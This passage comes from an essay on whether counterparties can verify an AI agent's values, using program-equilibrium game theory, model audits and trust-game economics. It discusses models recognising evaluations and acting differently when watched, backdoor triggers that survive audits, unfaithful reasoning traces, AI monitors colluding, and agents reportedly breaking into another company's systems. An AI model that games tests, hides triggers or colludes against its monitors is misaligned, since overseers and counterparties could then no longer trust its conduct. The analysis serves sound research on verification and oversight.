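An attempt to repeat one of these findings failed. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) retested one central result from each of 26 papers, and 14 of the results held up. For the paper by Jordan and colleagues, they used 1,826 observations, compared with 735 in the original. They chose their sample sizes to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting an effect two thirds as large as the original. FORRT records this replication as failed and lists no others. The team retested only one result, so the failure does not refute the whole paper, but the claim that people try to look trustworthy by helping without calculating now has much weaker support than the footbridge finding.

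### Which parts of ethics the argument supports

The argument most strongly supports keeping promises and being honest with partners. People who rely on a promise benefit directly when their partner keeps it, so they have reason to look for partners who will. The argument also supports fairness when people can leave, because they will avoid someone who demands €3 out of €4 if others ask for less. When they cannot leave, being visibly ready to punish can be more profitable than being fair.

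Honesty between partners can also harm everyone else. In the original story of the prisoner's dilemma, the two suspects cooperate by staying silent about a crime, and each would like an accomplice who keeps his word. Firms that fix prices face a similar problem, since each gains by secretly undercutting the others. A visibly loyal executive would be valuable to such a cartel, and his loyalty would help keep prices high for its customers.

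Partner choice favors care for the weak and for outsiders only indirectly. If the same sympathy makes a person both gentle with strangers and honest with partners, a partner can judge his honesty partly by how he treats strangers. Sympathetic people then have an advantage as long as gentleness and honesty go together and partners have no better evidence. If partners could observe his honesty toward them directly, they would no longer need to know how he treats anyone else.

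## Whether an AI's values can be verified

People who judge a stranger after a conversation are right about 60 per cent of the time, which is rarely accurate enough for people to benefit from having a visible conscience. An AI agent could be much easier to judge because it consists of computer files. In principle, the other party to a deal could read those files, copy them and run them many times before relying on the agent. Game theorists studied agents that can be inspected like this long before AI systems could negotiate, and their ideal case shows what verification would have to achieve.

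### Programs that read each other

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) had each player in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma submit a computer program instead of choosing a move. He started from John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. A program can therefore inspect its partner before it acts. Tennenholtz proposed a program that cooperates if its partner's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

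If both players of the running example submit this program, the texts match and each player gets 4. A player who wants to take 6 has to submit a different text, but then his partner's program defects and he gets at most 2. Neither player can gain by changing only his own program, and Tennenholtz called such a pair of programs a program equilibrium. The players cooperate without needing a second meeting, a penalty or guilt. This also respects Binmore's objection to Gauthier, because the rules of the new game explicitly let players bind themselves and show each other that they have done so.

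The sign that partners look for is an agent's entire program, so a mimic cannot copy the sign without also copying the conduct.

The same method supports many other outcomes. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any average payoffs that the players could reach by choosing their moves independently, provided that each player gets at least what she could guarantee herself if the others tried to minimize her payoff. In the running example that minimum is 2. Two programs that are fully visible to each other could therefore enforce an unfair arrangement in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates three times in four. The first player would average 3 and the second 4.5, and either would get no more than 2 by submitting a different program.

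However, an exact match is a fragile basis for trust. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that someone from a different community might write a slightly different version of the program, and the two versions would then defect on each other, even if they differed only in the name of one variable. The program would also defect on a partner that cooperates with everyone, because that partner is not an exact copy.

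### Proofs and simulations

One fix is a program that looks for a mathematical proof that its partner will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, the program will never cooperate with a partner that defects against it.

Two of these programs cooperate when they meet, even though each does so only if it can first prove that the other will. Let P be the statement that both cooperate. If a proof of P exists, each program will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. The programs can prove this conditional from their own code. Under a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. Both programs therefore find a proof of P and cooperate. This answers the circularity problem for Gauthier's constrained maximisers.

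Whether programs of this type cooperate depends heavily on where the burden of proof lies. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) used proof-checking software to work out how these programs treat one another when they can search only for proofs up to a certain length. One program cooperates unless it can prove that its partner will defect. Two copies of it defect on each other, because Löb's theorem also makes the expectation of defection self-fulfilling. When it meets the program that demands proof of cooperation, it cooperates and the other defects, so it would get 0 in the running example.

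Duclaux and colleagues solved this last case, previously an open problem, using symmetry. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout one program produces the other. The same swap turns any proof about the programs into another proof of equal length, so they must make opposite moves. No opponent can exploit the program that requires proof, so that program must defect while the other cooperates.

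Proofs work for short programs with clear rules. Cooper and colleagues note that if the partner is a large neural network, proving anything about its output may be difficult or impossible. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that does not need proofs. With a small probability ε, it cooperates. Otherwise, it simulates its partner playing against it and copies the partner's move. Oesterheld compares it to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that begins by cooperating and then copies the partner's previous move.

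Without the ε, two such programs would simulate each other forever. The ε gives each simulated program some chance of cooperating without running another simulation. When one does, the chain ends and every program above it copies that cooperation, so two of these programs always cooperate.

Now suppose that one of them meets an agent that always defects. The program cooperates with probability ε, which gives the cheat 6, and otherwise it foresees the defection and defects too, which gives him 2. His average is

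6ε + 2(1 − ε) = 2 + 4ε.

He would get 4 by cooperating and 2 + 4ε by cheating, so he gains nothing by cheating if ε is at most 0.5. Cheating only some of the time does not help either. If he cooperates with probability *c*, his average is 2 + 4ε + *c*(2 − 4ε), which rises with *c* when ε is below 0.5.

| ε | Cheat's average | Program's average against the cheat | Average length of the chain when two such programs meet |
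|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 20 |
| 0.10 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 0.50 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 1.3 |

A small ε is safer but requires more computing. With three players, each program has two partners to simulate, so the chain can branch and the number of simulations may grow without end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs a shared sequence of random numbers that fixes in advance how deep the simulations go.

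The method only requires running the partner, not understanding how it works, so it could in principle apply to a neural network. But it assumes that the partner behaves the same way in the simulation as in the real game. An agent that could tell the difference would cooperate in every simulation, defect in the real game and collect 6.

### What language models did with open code

Until recently, people had to write the programs for such games by hand. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether large language models could write and read them. They first showed models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right about 88 per cent of the time, and about 84 per cent after the experimenters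 replaced every name in the code with a random string. Strategies that involve chance were harder to predict.

This is much easier than predicting a stranger's choices, because the code contains the answer. The strategies also came from a public library, so the models' training data may have included discussions of them.

In the next experiment, copies of Kimi K2, a model whose weights are public, wrote programs to play against each other. Some copies aimed to maximise their payoff, others aimed to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and the rest had permission to deceive. In each of ten stages, each copy saw its opponent's program from the previous stage and wrote a new one. The programs then played ten rounds of either a prisoner's dilemma or the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid collecting coins, and a player whose colour matches a coin loses two points when the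 opponent takes it.

All three types generally earned most against the cooperative agents. The other two types exploited them only moderately, and the deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs to simulate a population in which successful types multiply. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive ones were both stable. In the Coin Game, agents that cared only about their payoff took over.

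Open code did not give the principled type a general advantage. One reason may be that the agents could rewrite their programs at every stage. A program binds its author only while it runs, and the opponent cannot inspect the model that will write the next one. Each model also described its strategy before writing the code, and its opponent never saw that description. Programs read their opponents' code most in the first stage, and later ones relied more on how earlier games had gone.

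### When agents see only part of each other

Real agents will rarely see all of each other's code. In the second half of their paper, Duclaux and colleagues give each program only a clue about its partner: a probability for each of eight possible programs. A program cooperates if the clue makes it likely enough that the partner is one it would cooperate with. Transparency ranges from 0, when the clue reveals nothing, to 1, when it identifies the partner exactly.

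Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency rose. Among programs that required a probability of at least 0.8, mutual defection was the only equilibrium outcome at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48 an equilibrium with full cooperation appeared, and every simulated population reached it. When programs required a probability of only 0.5, the transparency threshold was 0.14 for clues about how the partner behaves and 0.07 for clues about the text of its code. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency. The exact numbers depend on the eight programs and the payoffs, but in these simulations substantial cooperation was possible with limited knowledge.

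The paper also contains a theorem about when clues are useless. Suppose each player can replace her program with another that looks the same to her partner but acts differently. Pure strategies can then sustain only the outcomes they could sustain in the original game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. This is a precise version of the argument about mimics. The usefulness of information depends on whether it would change if the agent's conduct changed, however much information there is. Duclaux and colleagues apply the theorem to testing. If a counterparty knows only how an agent behaved on certain tests, the agent can safely behave differently everywhere else, unless it cannot tell a test from a real deal.

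Duclaux and colleagues worry mainly that AI agents may cooperate when people don't want them to. Developers sometimes use one AI system to monitor another. If each would gain by reporting the other, the two are in a prisoner's dilemma, and mutual cooperation means that both stay silent. Duclaux and colleagues therefore treat full cooperation in their model as collusion and suggest that designers might limit what AI agents can learn about each other. But a counterparty who wants to verify an agent's values would want to learn more about it. The two aims are compatible only if people can inspect agents in ways that the agents cannot use on one another.

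### What a counterparty can check in a real model

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers adjusted during training. Anyone who has the weights can read them, but they contain no written list of the model's rules. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, note that different sets of weights can produce the same behaviour, so comparing two models number by number reveals little about whether they would act alike. They propose that agents instead act through readable source code that a language model writes and interprets. For a narrow deal, a firm could have its AI draft a short program to conduct the negotiation, though the program would have the same gaps as a contract.

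For anything broader, the counterparty has to combine several kinds of evidence. The easiest to obtain is the developer's statement of what it wants the model to be. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which covers, among other things, whose instructions should prevail when they conflict. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, in which it asks Claude to be honest and considerate toward the other party in a negotiation without representing that party's interests. This is close to a description of a principled agent. Such a document gives outsiders a standard for judging the model's conduct and puts the developer's reputation at risk if the model falls short, but it doesn't show that the training worked.

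Under the Agent2Agent protocol, which Google introduced in 2025 so that agents from different companies could work together, each agent can publish an Agent Card, a file with its name, provider, address, skills and login requirements. The provider, the firm that runs the agent, writes the card and can sign it cryptographically so that a counterparty can check who issued it and that nobody has altered it. But a card that lists contract negotiation as a skill does not show whether the agent will bluff, and an opportunist can publish the same card as anyone else.

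Cryptography can provide firmer evidence of which model is running. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) describes trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor that even the computer's owner cannot look into or tamper with. The hardware calculates and signs a fingerprint of the software and weights inside, and the fingerprint changes if anyone alters them. The counterparty compares this fingerprint with that of a model that independent experts have examined. On one recent line of AI chips, the protection slows the model by no more than 7 per cent.

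Secure hardware can sign a fingerprint of the model it is running as proof of which model is in use. This prevents a firm from having one model audited and then secretly using another, but it doesn't show what the model's values are. The fingerprint must also cover the agent's instructions and tools, since the same model can behave very differently with different ones. Researchers have extracted secrets from such hardware by observing its timing and memory use, and someone who stole the signing key could forge the proof.

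The same technology can sometimes make values unnecessary. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that buyers want to inspect information before they pay for it, but have no reason to pay once they have seen it. Schlegel and Sun suggest that the buyer's AI agent could inspect the information inside the sealed environment and provably forget it if the buyer declines. The seller would have to trust the hardware, but not the agent's values. This works for a particular promise that hardware can enforce, just as the hostages in Raub's model worked for promises that money could secure.

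System cards and audits show how a particular version of an AI behaved in the situations tested. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a new model, describing the tests it ran and their results. Outside auditors can run their own tests, which reduces the risk that the developer chose flattering ones. Neither shows how the AI would behave in untested situations, or whether it behaved well because somebody was watching.

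Researchers might be able to answer that last question with evidence from inside the model, such as patterns in a network's activity that accompany deception or the pursuit of a hidden aim. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what it was. Three teams succeeded. The fourth team failed. It could only converse with the model and had no access to its weights or training data, and most counterparties today have the same limits.

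Internal patterns associated with deception are the closest AI equivalent to a blush, because they can reveal deception involuntarily. They are useful as long as the model does not control them. But if a developer trained a model until the detector stopped reacting, the training might remove the pattern and leave the deception. An absence of warning signs is therefore more convincing if nobody used the detector during training.

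### Conduct that changes after the test

The biggest problem with testing is that models can often recognise a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of ordinary use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and human judges scored 0.92. Recognising a test may change how a model behaves. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), Anthropic reported that suppressing the model's internal representations of being tested made misbehaviour somewhat more common in some cases.

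Suppose a counterparty tests an agent once and makes a deal only if the agent behaves honestly. By the same arithmetic as for human mimics, an opportunistic agent in the running example gains by cheating if it recognises more than half of all tests and never mistakes a real deal for a test.

More tests help if the agent has to recognise each one separately. An agent that recognises 90 per cent of tests will get through seven in a row less than half the time, so seven are enough to make its strategy unprofitable. At 99 per cent the counterparty needs 69 tests, and at 99.9 per cent, 693. An AI can easily take that many tests, which is an advantage over interviewing people. The calculation fails if all the tests share a giveaway, such as fictional company names or files that are too tidy. An agent that has noticed the giveaway can recognise every test, so running more achieves nothing.

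An AI's conduct can also vary with how a situation is presented. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) studied how frontier models treat other models in a simulated economy. An agent earns credits by completing tasks, pays 10 credits a round for upkeep and faces shutdown if its balance falls below zero. It chooses between packages of tasks that benefit itself and another model to different degrees. Changing how the task was framed or which role was suggested to the agent could alter its behaviour dramatically. A model that is generous in one role and ruthless in another lacks the stable disposition that a counterparty needs.

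Even consistent cooperation is ambiguous, because an agent may help another out of concern for it, because they share a goal, or because it expects something in return. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, reports described agents that gave up their own chance of success to help others. Perrault and Wilder argue that the public evidence is not enough to determine why. They recommend experiments in which the possible motives predict different choices. For instance, researchers can vary whether the other model will find out what the agent did. If the agent cooperates less when the other model will not find out, it was cooperating at least partly because of what that model might do later. This tests directly for opportunism, but only if the agent believes what the researchers tell it.

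Many models produce a long text, the reasoning trace, before they answer. A reader can check the trace for plans to cheat, but it may omit what actually determined the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues slipped hints into questions. When the hints changed the models' answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. In its *Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra* of September 2026, OpenAI reported that reasoning traces had become less revealing. Developers also usually keep the full traces private, so a counterparty may never see them.

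A firm may also change the model after the audit. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples of computer code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful or deceptive answers to selected unrelated questions about 20 per cent of the time. A cryptographic fingerprint of the weights would expose such a change, because further training alters them. But in another version of the experiment, the model misbehaved only when its instructions contained a particular trigger. If a firm planted such a trigger before the audit, the fingerprint would still match, and auditors who did not know the trigger would probably find nothing wrong.

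Ordinary instructions raise the same problem in a milder form. A firm can tell its agent to conceal a defect in the goods without altering the model. Whether the agent obeys depends on the strength of its commitments, so auditors have to test it with the kinds of instructions a dishonest principal would give. A counterparty could also ask to see the instructions, but they are likely to contain things the principal has a legitimate reason to hide, such as the highest price he will pay.

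### Identity and reputation

When nobody can verify an agent's character, a good record is the natural substitute, but the record has to belong to a particular agent. A person has one body and one past, whereas AI agents, as Perrault and Wilder observe, "can be copied, branched, fine-tuned, and more". They add that reputation may not restrain an agent that does not care what happens to its future continuations.

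A track record could belong to an exact version of a model. Every copy would add to it, so it would grow quickly and cover situations that no single copy had faced, but it would end when the developer replaced that version. The record could instead belong to the firm that runs the agent. It would last longer, but the counterparty would then be relying on the firm's reputation and would learn little about the AI.

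If agents can change their names, cheats can escape their records. In the running example, an agent that cheats, discards its name and reappears as a newcomer earns 6 every time if people trust newcomers. If newcomers must instead complete *m* fully supervised deals before anyone trusts them, earning 2 from each, the cheat averages (2*m* + 6)/(*m* + 1) per deal, compared with 4 for an established honest agent. One supervised deal removes the cheat's advantage, but six would be needed if cheating earned 16 instead of 6.

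Copying weakens the protection that a supervised waiting period offers. A firm can put a thousand copies through the period at once, at little cost beyond the computing, and keep them in reserve. When one cheats and loses its reputation, the firm replaces it with another. Waiting periods therefore deter cheating only if each new identity is expensive or if others can trace every copy to the firm.

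No common system for verifying an AI's values exists yet. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) list standards for agent identity among the gaps in current infrastructure. They distinguish between systems that one organisation controls, shared platforms with agreed rules, and the open internet, where agents meet without a central authority. A platform can require registration and expel a firm whose agents cheat. Counterparties most need evidence about the agent itself on the open internet, where they may not know who is responsible for it.

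### Testing an AI compared with judging a person

An honest AI can demonstrate its honesty far more thoroughly than an honest person can. An examiner can give it 3,000 different chances to steal, erasing its memory after each one. If it never steals, and if the tests resemble real deals, she can be about 95 per cent confident that it would steal in fewer than one deal in a thousand. The owner of the distant office cannot stage thousands of temptations for a human manager, who would also know what to expect after the first few.

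The results of examining an AI apply to every exact copy of it. A thousand firms can rely on one examination, so the cost of scrutiny per deal is very small. In Frank's model with perfect but costly checks, a lower cost means fewer opportunists. But if the examiners missed a situation in which the AI cheats, every copy will cheat in that situation, and counterparties cannot protect themselves by spreading their business among the copies.

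Copying reduces the cost of deception in the same way. Each human opportunist has to learn to seem sincere, but a developer needs to train a convincing mimic only once. Even if the training costs 100,000 units in the running example, the cost is only 0.1 per deal if the copies make a million deals, far below the 2 that would remove the mimic's advantage. The deception can also be unintentional. A developer who keeps adjusting a model until it passes every test may end up with an honest model or with one that is good at recognising tests, and the test results will look the same.

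A counterparty who can run the partner's model herself has the best chance of telling an ethical agent from an opportunist. Like Oesterheld's program, she can place her partner in a copy of the actual deal, built from real documents that no developer has seen. She can already do this with a model whose weights are public. The agent's principal may object that she would also learn the lowest price his agent would accept. They could run the test in a sealed environment that reveals only whether the agent cheated, but someone both sides trust would still have to design a test that the agent believes is a real deal.

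## Whether value-laden AI would be a preferred partner

If a counterparty, the other side of a deal, could run such a test and trust the result, she would prefer an AI that will not cheat her. But the AI's principal, the person or firm it acts for, chooses which AI she faces, and may prefer one that will cheat her on request. In Frank's theory, the person with the conscience also collects the gains from having one. The gains from an AI's conscience go to its principal, so the principal has to want the AI to have one.

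An intent-aligned AI tries to do what its principal wants. A value-laden AI has its own ethical commitments and keeps them even when its principal wants otherwise. A counterparty can trust an intent-aligned AI only as far as she trusts its principal, whereas a value-laden AI can keep a promise that its principal now regrets.

### A supplier who has to go first

A furniture maker wants a hinge that no other firm uses. A supplier would have to buy a special machine to make it, and she could not sell the hinges to anyone else. A contract can fix the price, but the firm could still reject sound hinges as faulty until she offered a discount. An AI agent negotiates for the firm, inspects the deliveries and approves the payments.

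This is the trust game, with the running example's payoffs and the supplier as trustor. If she declines to buy the machine, each side gets 2. If she buys it and the firm inspects honestly, each side gets 4, but if the firm invents faults, it gets 6 and she gets 0. She knows nothing about the firm's owner. If his AI is intent-aligned, the inspections will be only as honest as he is, so she should buy only if she thinks he is at least 50 per cent likely to be fair. If she can verify that the AI is value-laden, she can buy the machine regardless of what she thinks of him.

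Some months later the owner is short of money and tells the AI to find faults. It refuses, so he misses out on an extra 2. But if the supplier had expected the AI to obey, she might never have bought the machine, leaving him with 2 in total.

Whether he does better overall depends on his suppliers. Suppose some check the buyer's AI and deal only if it is value-laden, some trust any buyer, and the rest trust nobody. The table gives the firm's average payoff per supplier, calculated from the running example.

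| Suppliers who check | Suppliers who trust any buyer | Value-laden AI | Intent-aligned AI, honest owner | Intent-aligned AI, dishonest owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 3.4 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| 30% | 30% | 3.2 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| 10% | 60% | 3.4 | 3.2 | 4.4 |

An honest owner gains from the value-laden AI whenever any suppliers check, because he never wanted to cheat and can now prove it. A dishonest owner gains only if more suppliers check than trust blindly, and when most trust any buyer, he does better with an AI that obeys him.

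The AI's scruples may also cost its owner money in ways unrelated to cheating. It might refuse a lawful but hard bargain, or pay extra because it disapproves of the supplier's wages. If such choices cost 0.5 per deal, the AI is worth having for an honest owner only if more than a quarter of his suppliers check. The supplier pays for honest inspections but gains nothing from the AI's opinions about other matters, so the owner has reason to prefer an AI with narrow principles.

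The supplier also worries that the owner could replace the AI. Once she has bought the machine, he could install a more obedient AI or inspect the hinges himself, so the AI's honesty protects her against later cheating only if he cannot take the inspections away from it. What the AI tells her during the negotiation is less vulnerable to this. If it truthfully says that the firm expects to order hinges for five years, that statement remains honest whatever the owner does later.

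Ao and Wu note that OpenAI and Anthropic both set some rules that users cannot override and allow other behaviour to be customised. Google lets developers vary some content filters, and xAI puts more emphasis on user control. A counterparty would need the agent's honesty towards her to be a rule that its principal cannot change.

### The advantage of having more options

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023) gives the most direct argument that principals will choose agents without firm ethical constraints. He imagines companies giving their AI agents goals together with constraints such as "don't lie" or "don't break the law". Less responsible companies weaken the legal constraint to "don't get caught breaking the law". An agent with this weaker constraint can do everything a strictly law-abiding one can, and it may occasionally do better by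 breaking the law when that is safe and profitable. Companies copy whatever works, and AI systems can change far faster than living things, so unscrupulous agents could soon become common. Hendrycks presents this as a speculative story, but he thinks it more likely than one in which responsible developers shape AI.

Like the simple argument for straightforward maximisation, this reasoning assumes that the other side's behaviour is fixed, but the supplier will refuse to deal with an AI that might invent faults. The owner gains 2 from the option to cheat once the supplier has bought the machine, but he loses 2 if that option stops her from buying it.

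Hendrycks's argument works better where nobody's trust is at stake. For example, a factory's AI might secretly dump waste in a river, affecting people downstream who had no deal with the factory that they could refuse. The argument also works where counterparties cannot tell ethical AIs from opportunistic ones, or have to deal with whichever one they meet.

He adds that reciprocity lasts only as long as each side has something to offer the other. AI systems far more capable than people might gain from cooperating with one another and have little reason to cooperate with people. Their reputation for honesty among other AI systems would then not help people, unless they were also honest with those who could not return it.

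### Commitments to values

A value-laden AI could help most with events nobody has foreseen. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) propose that AI negotiators make value-based commitments to one another. An agent could instead reveal its source code, or a utility function that assigns a number to every outcome, but they think only narrow kinds of agent can do this. A statement of values describes the outcomes an agent cares about and the norms it will follow in many situations.

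A commitment to fair dealing would cover the false rejection of hinges even if it didn't mention it. It would also cover a new safety standard that makes the hinges more expensive to produce, even if neither side had anticipated it. And if the supplier learns that the firm values steady deliveries more than a low price, the two agents can look for a better deal than either had in mind.

Such a commitment is also hard to rely on because it is so broad. Edelman and colleagues themselves criticise developers who state an AI's values as plain text. If a student asks an AI that is meant to be helpful for the answers to a take-home exam, it might give them, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without answering. The word "helpful" does not settle which. Knowing how an AI applies two principles does not reveal how it will behave when somebody adds a third. A supplier who reads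 that the firm's AI is "fair" therefore cannot be sure what the AI will do about the new safety standard.

Edelman and colleagues want more structured descriptions of values that would record why a value matters and how it relates to others. They concede that this work is still mostly theoretical. They also list preventing agents from falsely claiming to have principles as an open problem, so an agent could fake a value-based commitment just as a person can fake a smile.

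### Contracts without values

If the aim is only to make an AI agent's promises credible, contracts may be enough, even if the agent has no ethics. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent should pursue its principal's goals and cooperate when both sides gain. A person who gives an agent access to her bank account, for example, does not want it to give her money to charity because it thinks that would do more good.

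They tested this with a board game for two language models. Each player crosses a four-by-four board and gives up a chip of the same colour for each square. One starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue ones, so they often need each other's help. A player who reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for each chip left over. The players can promise to use their own chips for each other's later moves, but in the basic game nothing makes them keep the promise.

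Across six models, players failed to keep 32 per cent of these promises, either on purpose or because they had run out of chips. The rate ranged from 1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 per cent for the small model Qwen-3-30B.

In another version, the players first negotiated a contract. A separate model turned their agreement into a list of squares and payments, which both players had to approve. The game then made the payments automatically, and a player who could not pay scored zero. With these contracts, the players' combined score rose from 77 to 89 per cent of the maximum.

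The gain was clear on boards where neither player could reach the goal alone:

| Type of agreement | Games in which both players reached the goal |
|---|---|
| Unenforced promises only | 61% |
| Contract turned into code | 79% |
| Contract left in ordinary language | 46% |

In the last version, a judge model read the whole negotiation before each move and decided whether the agreement covered that move. These ordinary-language contracts promised about as many squares as the coded ones, but neither kind covered quite enough to finish the game. Players with a coded contract kept making deals, while those with an ordinary-language contract made fewer, often explaining that the contract made more trading unnecessary. The poor result is weak evidence against broader commitments because it came from complacency, not from misreading the agreement.

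Contracts helped the weaker side but did not remove differences in power. On boards where only one player needed help, coded contracts raised that player's average score by 68 per cent and left the stronger player's about the same. When players instead negotiated over a share of the final points, the terms were often lopsided, and on 39 per cent of these boards only one side received anything from the other.

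In every game, a model was paired with a copy of itself, and every possible event was known in advance. Wyse and colleagues accept that precise contracts may do worse when people cannot foresee every outcome. The hinge deal is such a case, so the result supports a contract covering the price more than one covering the inspections.

A principal could go further by telling an intent-aligned AI to treat the supplier fairly and ignore any later order to the contrary, then using secure hardware to prove to her that he cannot change this. The AI would then behave towards her much like a value-laden one. She does not care whether its fairness came from the developer's training or the principal's instructions, as long as the principal cannot undo it. But the AI must also follow the instruction when doing so goes against the principal's interests, and a signed instruction does not prove that it will.

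### When people choose between a moral AI and a free one

Ao and Wu study what happens when many people make this choice and the results change the makeup of the population. In their model, each person has an AI that plays the prisoner's dilemma for her. She can choose a moral AI, which can only cooperate, or an unconstrained one, which lets her cooperate or defect. Both players see each other's choice of AI before they play. The moral AI need not have any values, so the model applies equally whether a conscience, a locked instruction or a piece of code makes it cooperate.

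Some people are selfish and care only about their payoffs. The others are conditional cooperators, who get an extra benefit *b* from mutual cooperation. With *b* = 3 in the running example, mutual cooperation is worth 7 to a conditional cooperator and cheating a cooperator is worth 6, so she cooperates if she expects her partner to. Nobody can see which type another person is.

Without AI, conditional cooperators behave like the agents with guilt described earlier. If they make up less than two thirds of the population, everyone defects and earns 2.

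Now let one conditional cooperator adopt the moral AI when nobody else has. Let *x* be the share of conditional cooperators. When she meets another of them, he sees that she is bound to cooperate and cooperates too, which is worth 7 to her. When she meets a selfish person, he cheats her and she gets 0. Her average is 7*x*, compared with 2 if she keeps the unconstrained AI. She gains by adopting if *x* is above

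(P − S)/(R + *b* − S) = 2/7,

or about 29 per cent. Between 29 and 67 per cent, the moral AI therefore makes cooperation possible where it would otherwise have failed. Hendrycks's argument leaves this effect out.

Not every conditional cooperator adopts the moral AI. A conditional cooperator with an unconstrained AI already cooperates with people who have the moral one, so adopting it would help her only with people who have unconstrained AI. As more conditional cooperators adopt the moral AI, a larger share of the people with unconstrained AI are selfish. Adoption stops when the risk of meeting a selfish person cancels the gain. The table below gives the resulting payoffs for the running example, without the benefit *b*.

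| Share of conditional cooperators | Share of them who adopt moral AI | Their average payoff | Selfish people's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 7% | 1.98 | 2.08 |
| 0.40 | 40% | 2.03 | 2.64 |
| 0.50 | 60% | 2.24 | 3.20 |
| 0.60 | 73% | 2.53 | 3.76 |

Selfish people gain most because they can see who has the moral AI and cheat them. They do not adopt it themselves because they would lose the payoff of 6 they get from each adopter. When conditional cooperators make up half the population, those who adopt the AI earn 2 on average, no more than they earned when everyone defected. They still prefer it because they value cooperation for its own sake.

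As in other models of the indirect evolutionary approach, material payoffs then decide which preferences spread. Selfish people earn more, so their share grows and the share of conditional cooperators falls towards 2/7, at which point nobody wants the moral AI. Without the AI, a population that began with equal numbers of each type would have stayed that way, because everyone would have defected and earned 2. With it, the population cooperates for a time, then returns to universal defection with fewer conditional cooperators than before. Ao and Wu call the moral AI "self-liquidating". They agree with Hendrycks that the constrained AI disappears, but for almost the opposite reason. In their model, people want the AI because it is constrained, but its use reduces the number of people who want it.

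If people in the model see a partner's choice of AI only some of the time, the moral AI becomes less useful and they abandon it sooner. When they see it 80 per cent of the time, the cut-off in the running example rises from 0.29 to 0.36. Poorer visibility ends the exploitation earlier, which leaves more conditional cooperators in the population.

Rare failures have the opposite effect. Suppose the moral AI fails to bind its user one time in ten, leaving her free to cheat. Conditional cooperators still trust the AI because it nearly always works, and the user can sometimes protect herself or take advantage of her partner. This makes the AI slightly more attractive, so people keep using it until the share of conditional cooperators falls to 0.27.

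The right to refuse a partner can stop the decline. In one equilibrium, everyone, including selfish people, adopts the moral AI and refuses to deal with anyone who hasn't. Everyone earns 4, so neither type spreads.

But refusal does not always have this effect. Suppose a refused deal leaves each side with 1, and a fifth of the population are conditional cooperators. In another equilibrium, the cooperators all use the moral AI and refuse everyone else, while selfish people deal only with one another. The cooperators then average 1.6 and the selfish 1.8, because the cooperators turn down so many deals. Without the right to refuse, nobody would adopt the moral AI with that share of cooperators, and both types would earn 2.

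### An AI that cooperates only with its like

The decline depends on Ao and Wu's moral AI being unusually generous. It cooperates even with a partner who has visibly kept the ability to cheat and is certain to do so. A principled agent has no duty to cooperate in that case, and neither Gauthier's constrained maximiser nor a sensible business partner would.

The following new calculation uses the running example but is not part of Ao and Wu's paper. It replaces their moral AI with one that cooperates with users of the same AI and defects against everyone else. Suppose fewer than two thirds of people are conditional cooperators, so nobody trusts strangers. If a share *m* of the population has adopted the new AI, each adopter earns 4 from other adopters and 2 from everyone else, for an average of 2 + 2*m*. People without it earn 2, because everyone defects against them.

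A selfish person therefore gains as much by adopting the AI as a conditional cooperator does. He can't exploit the adopters, because they cooperate only with people who cannot cheat them. A lone adopter gains nothing, but once there are a few, everyone else has a reason to join them. When everyone has adopted the AI, both types earn 4, so the share of conditional cooperators stays the same and demand for the AI doesn't fade.

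Such an AI would not spread at first where more than two thirds of people are conditional cooperators and already trust strangers. It would defect against honest people who have ordinary AI. They would foresee this and defect in return, so its user would get a payoff of only 2.

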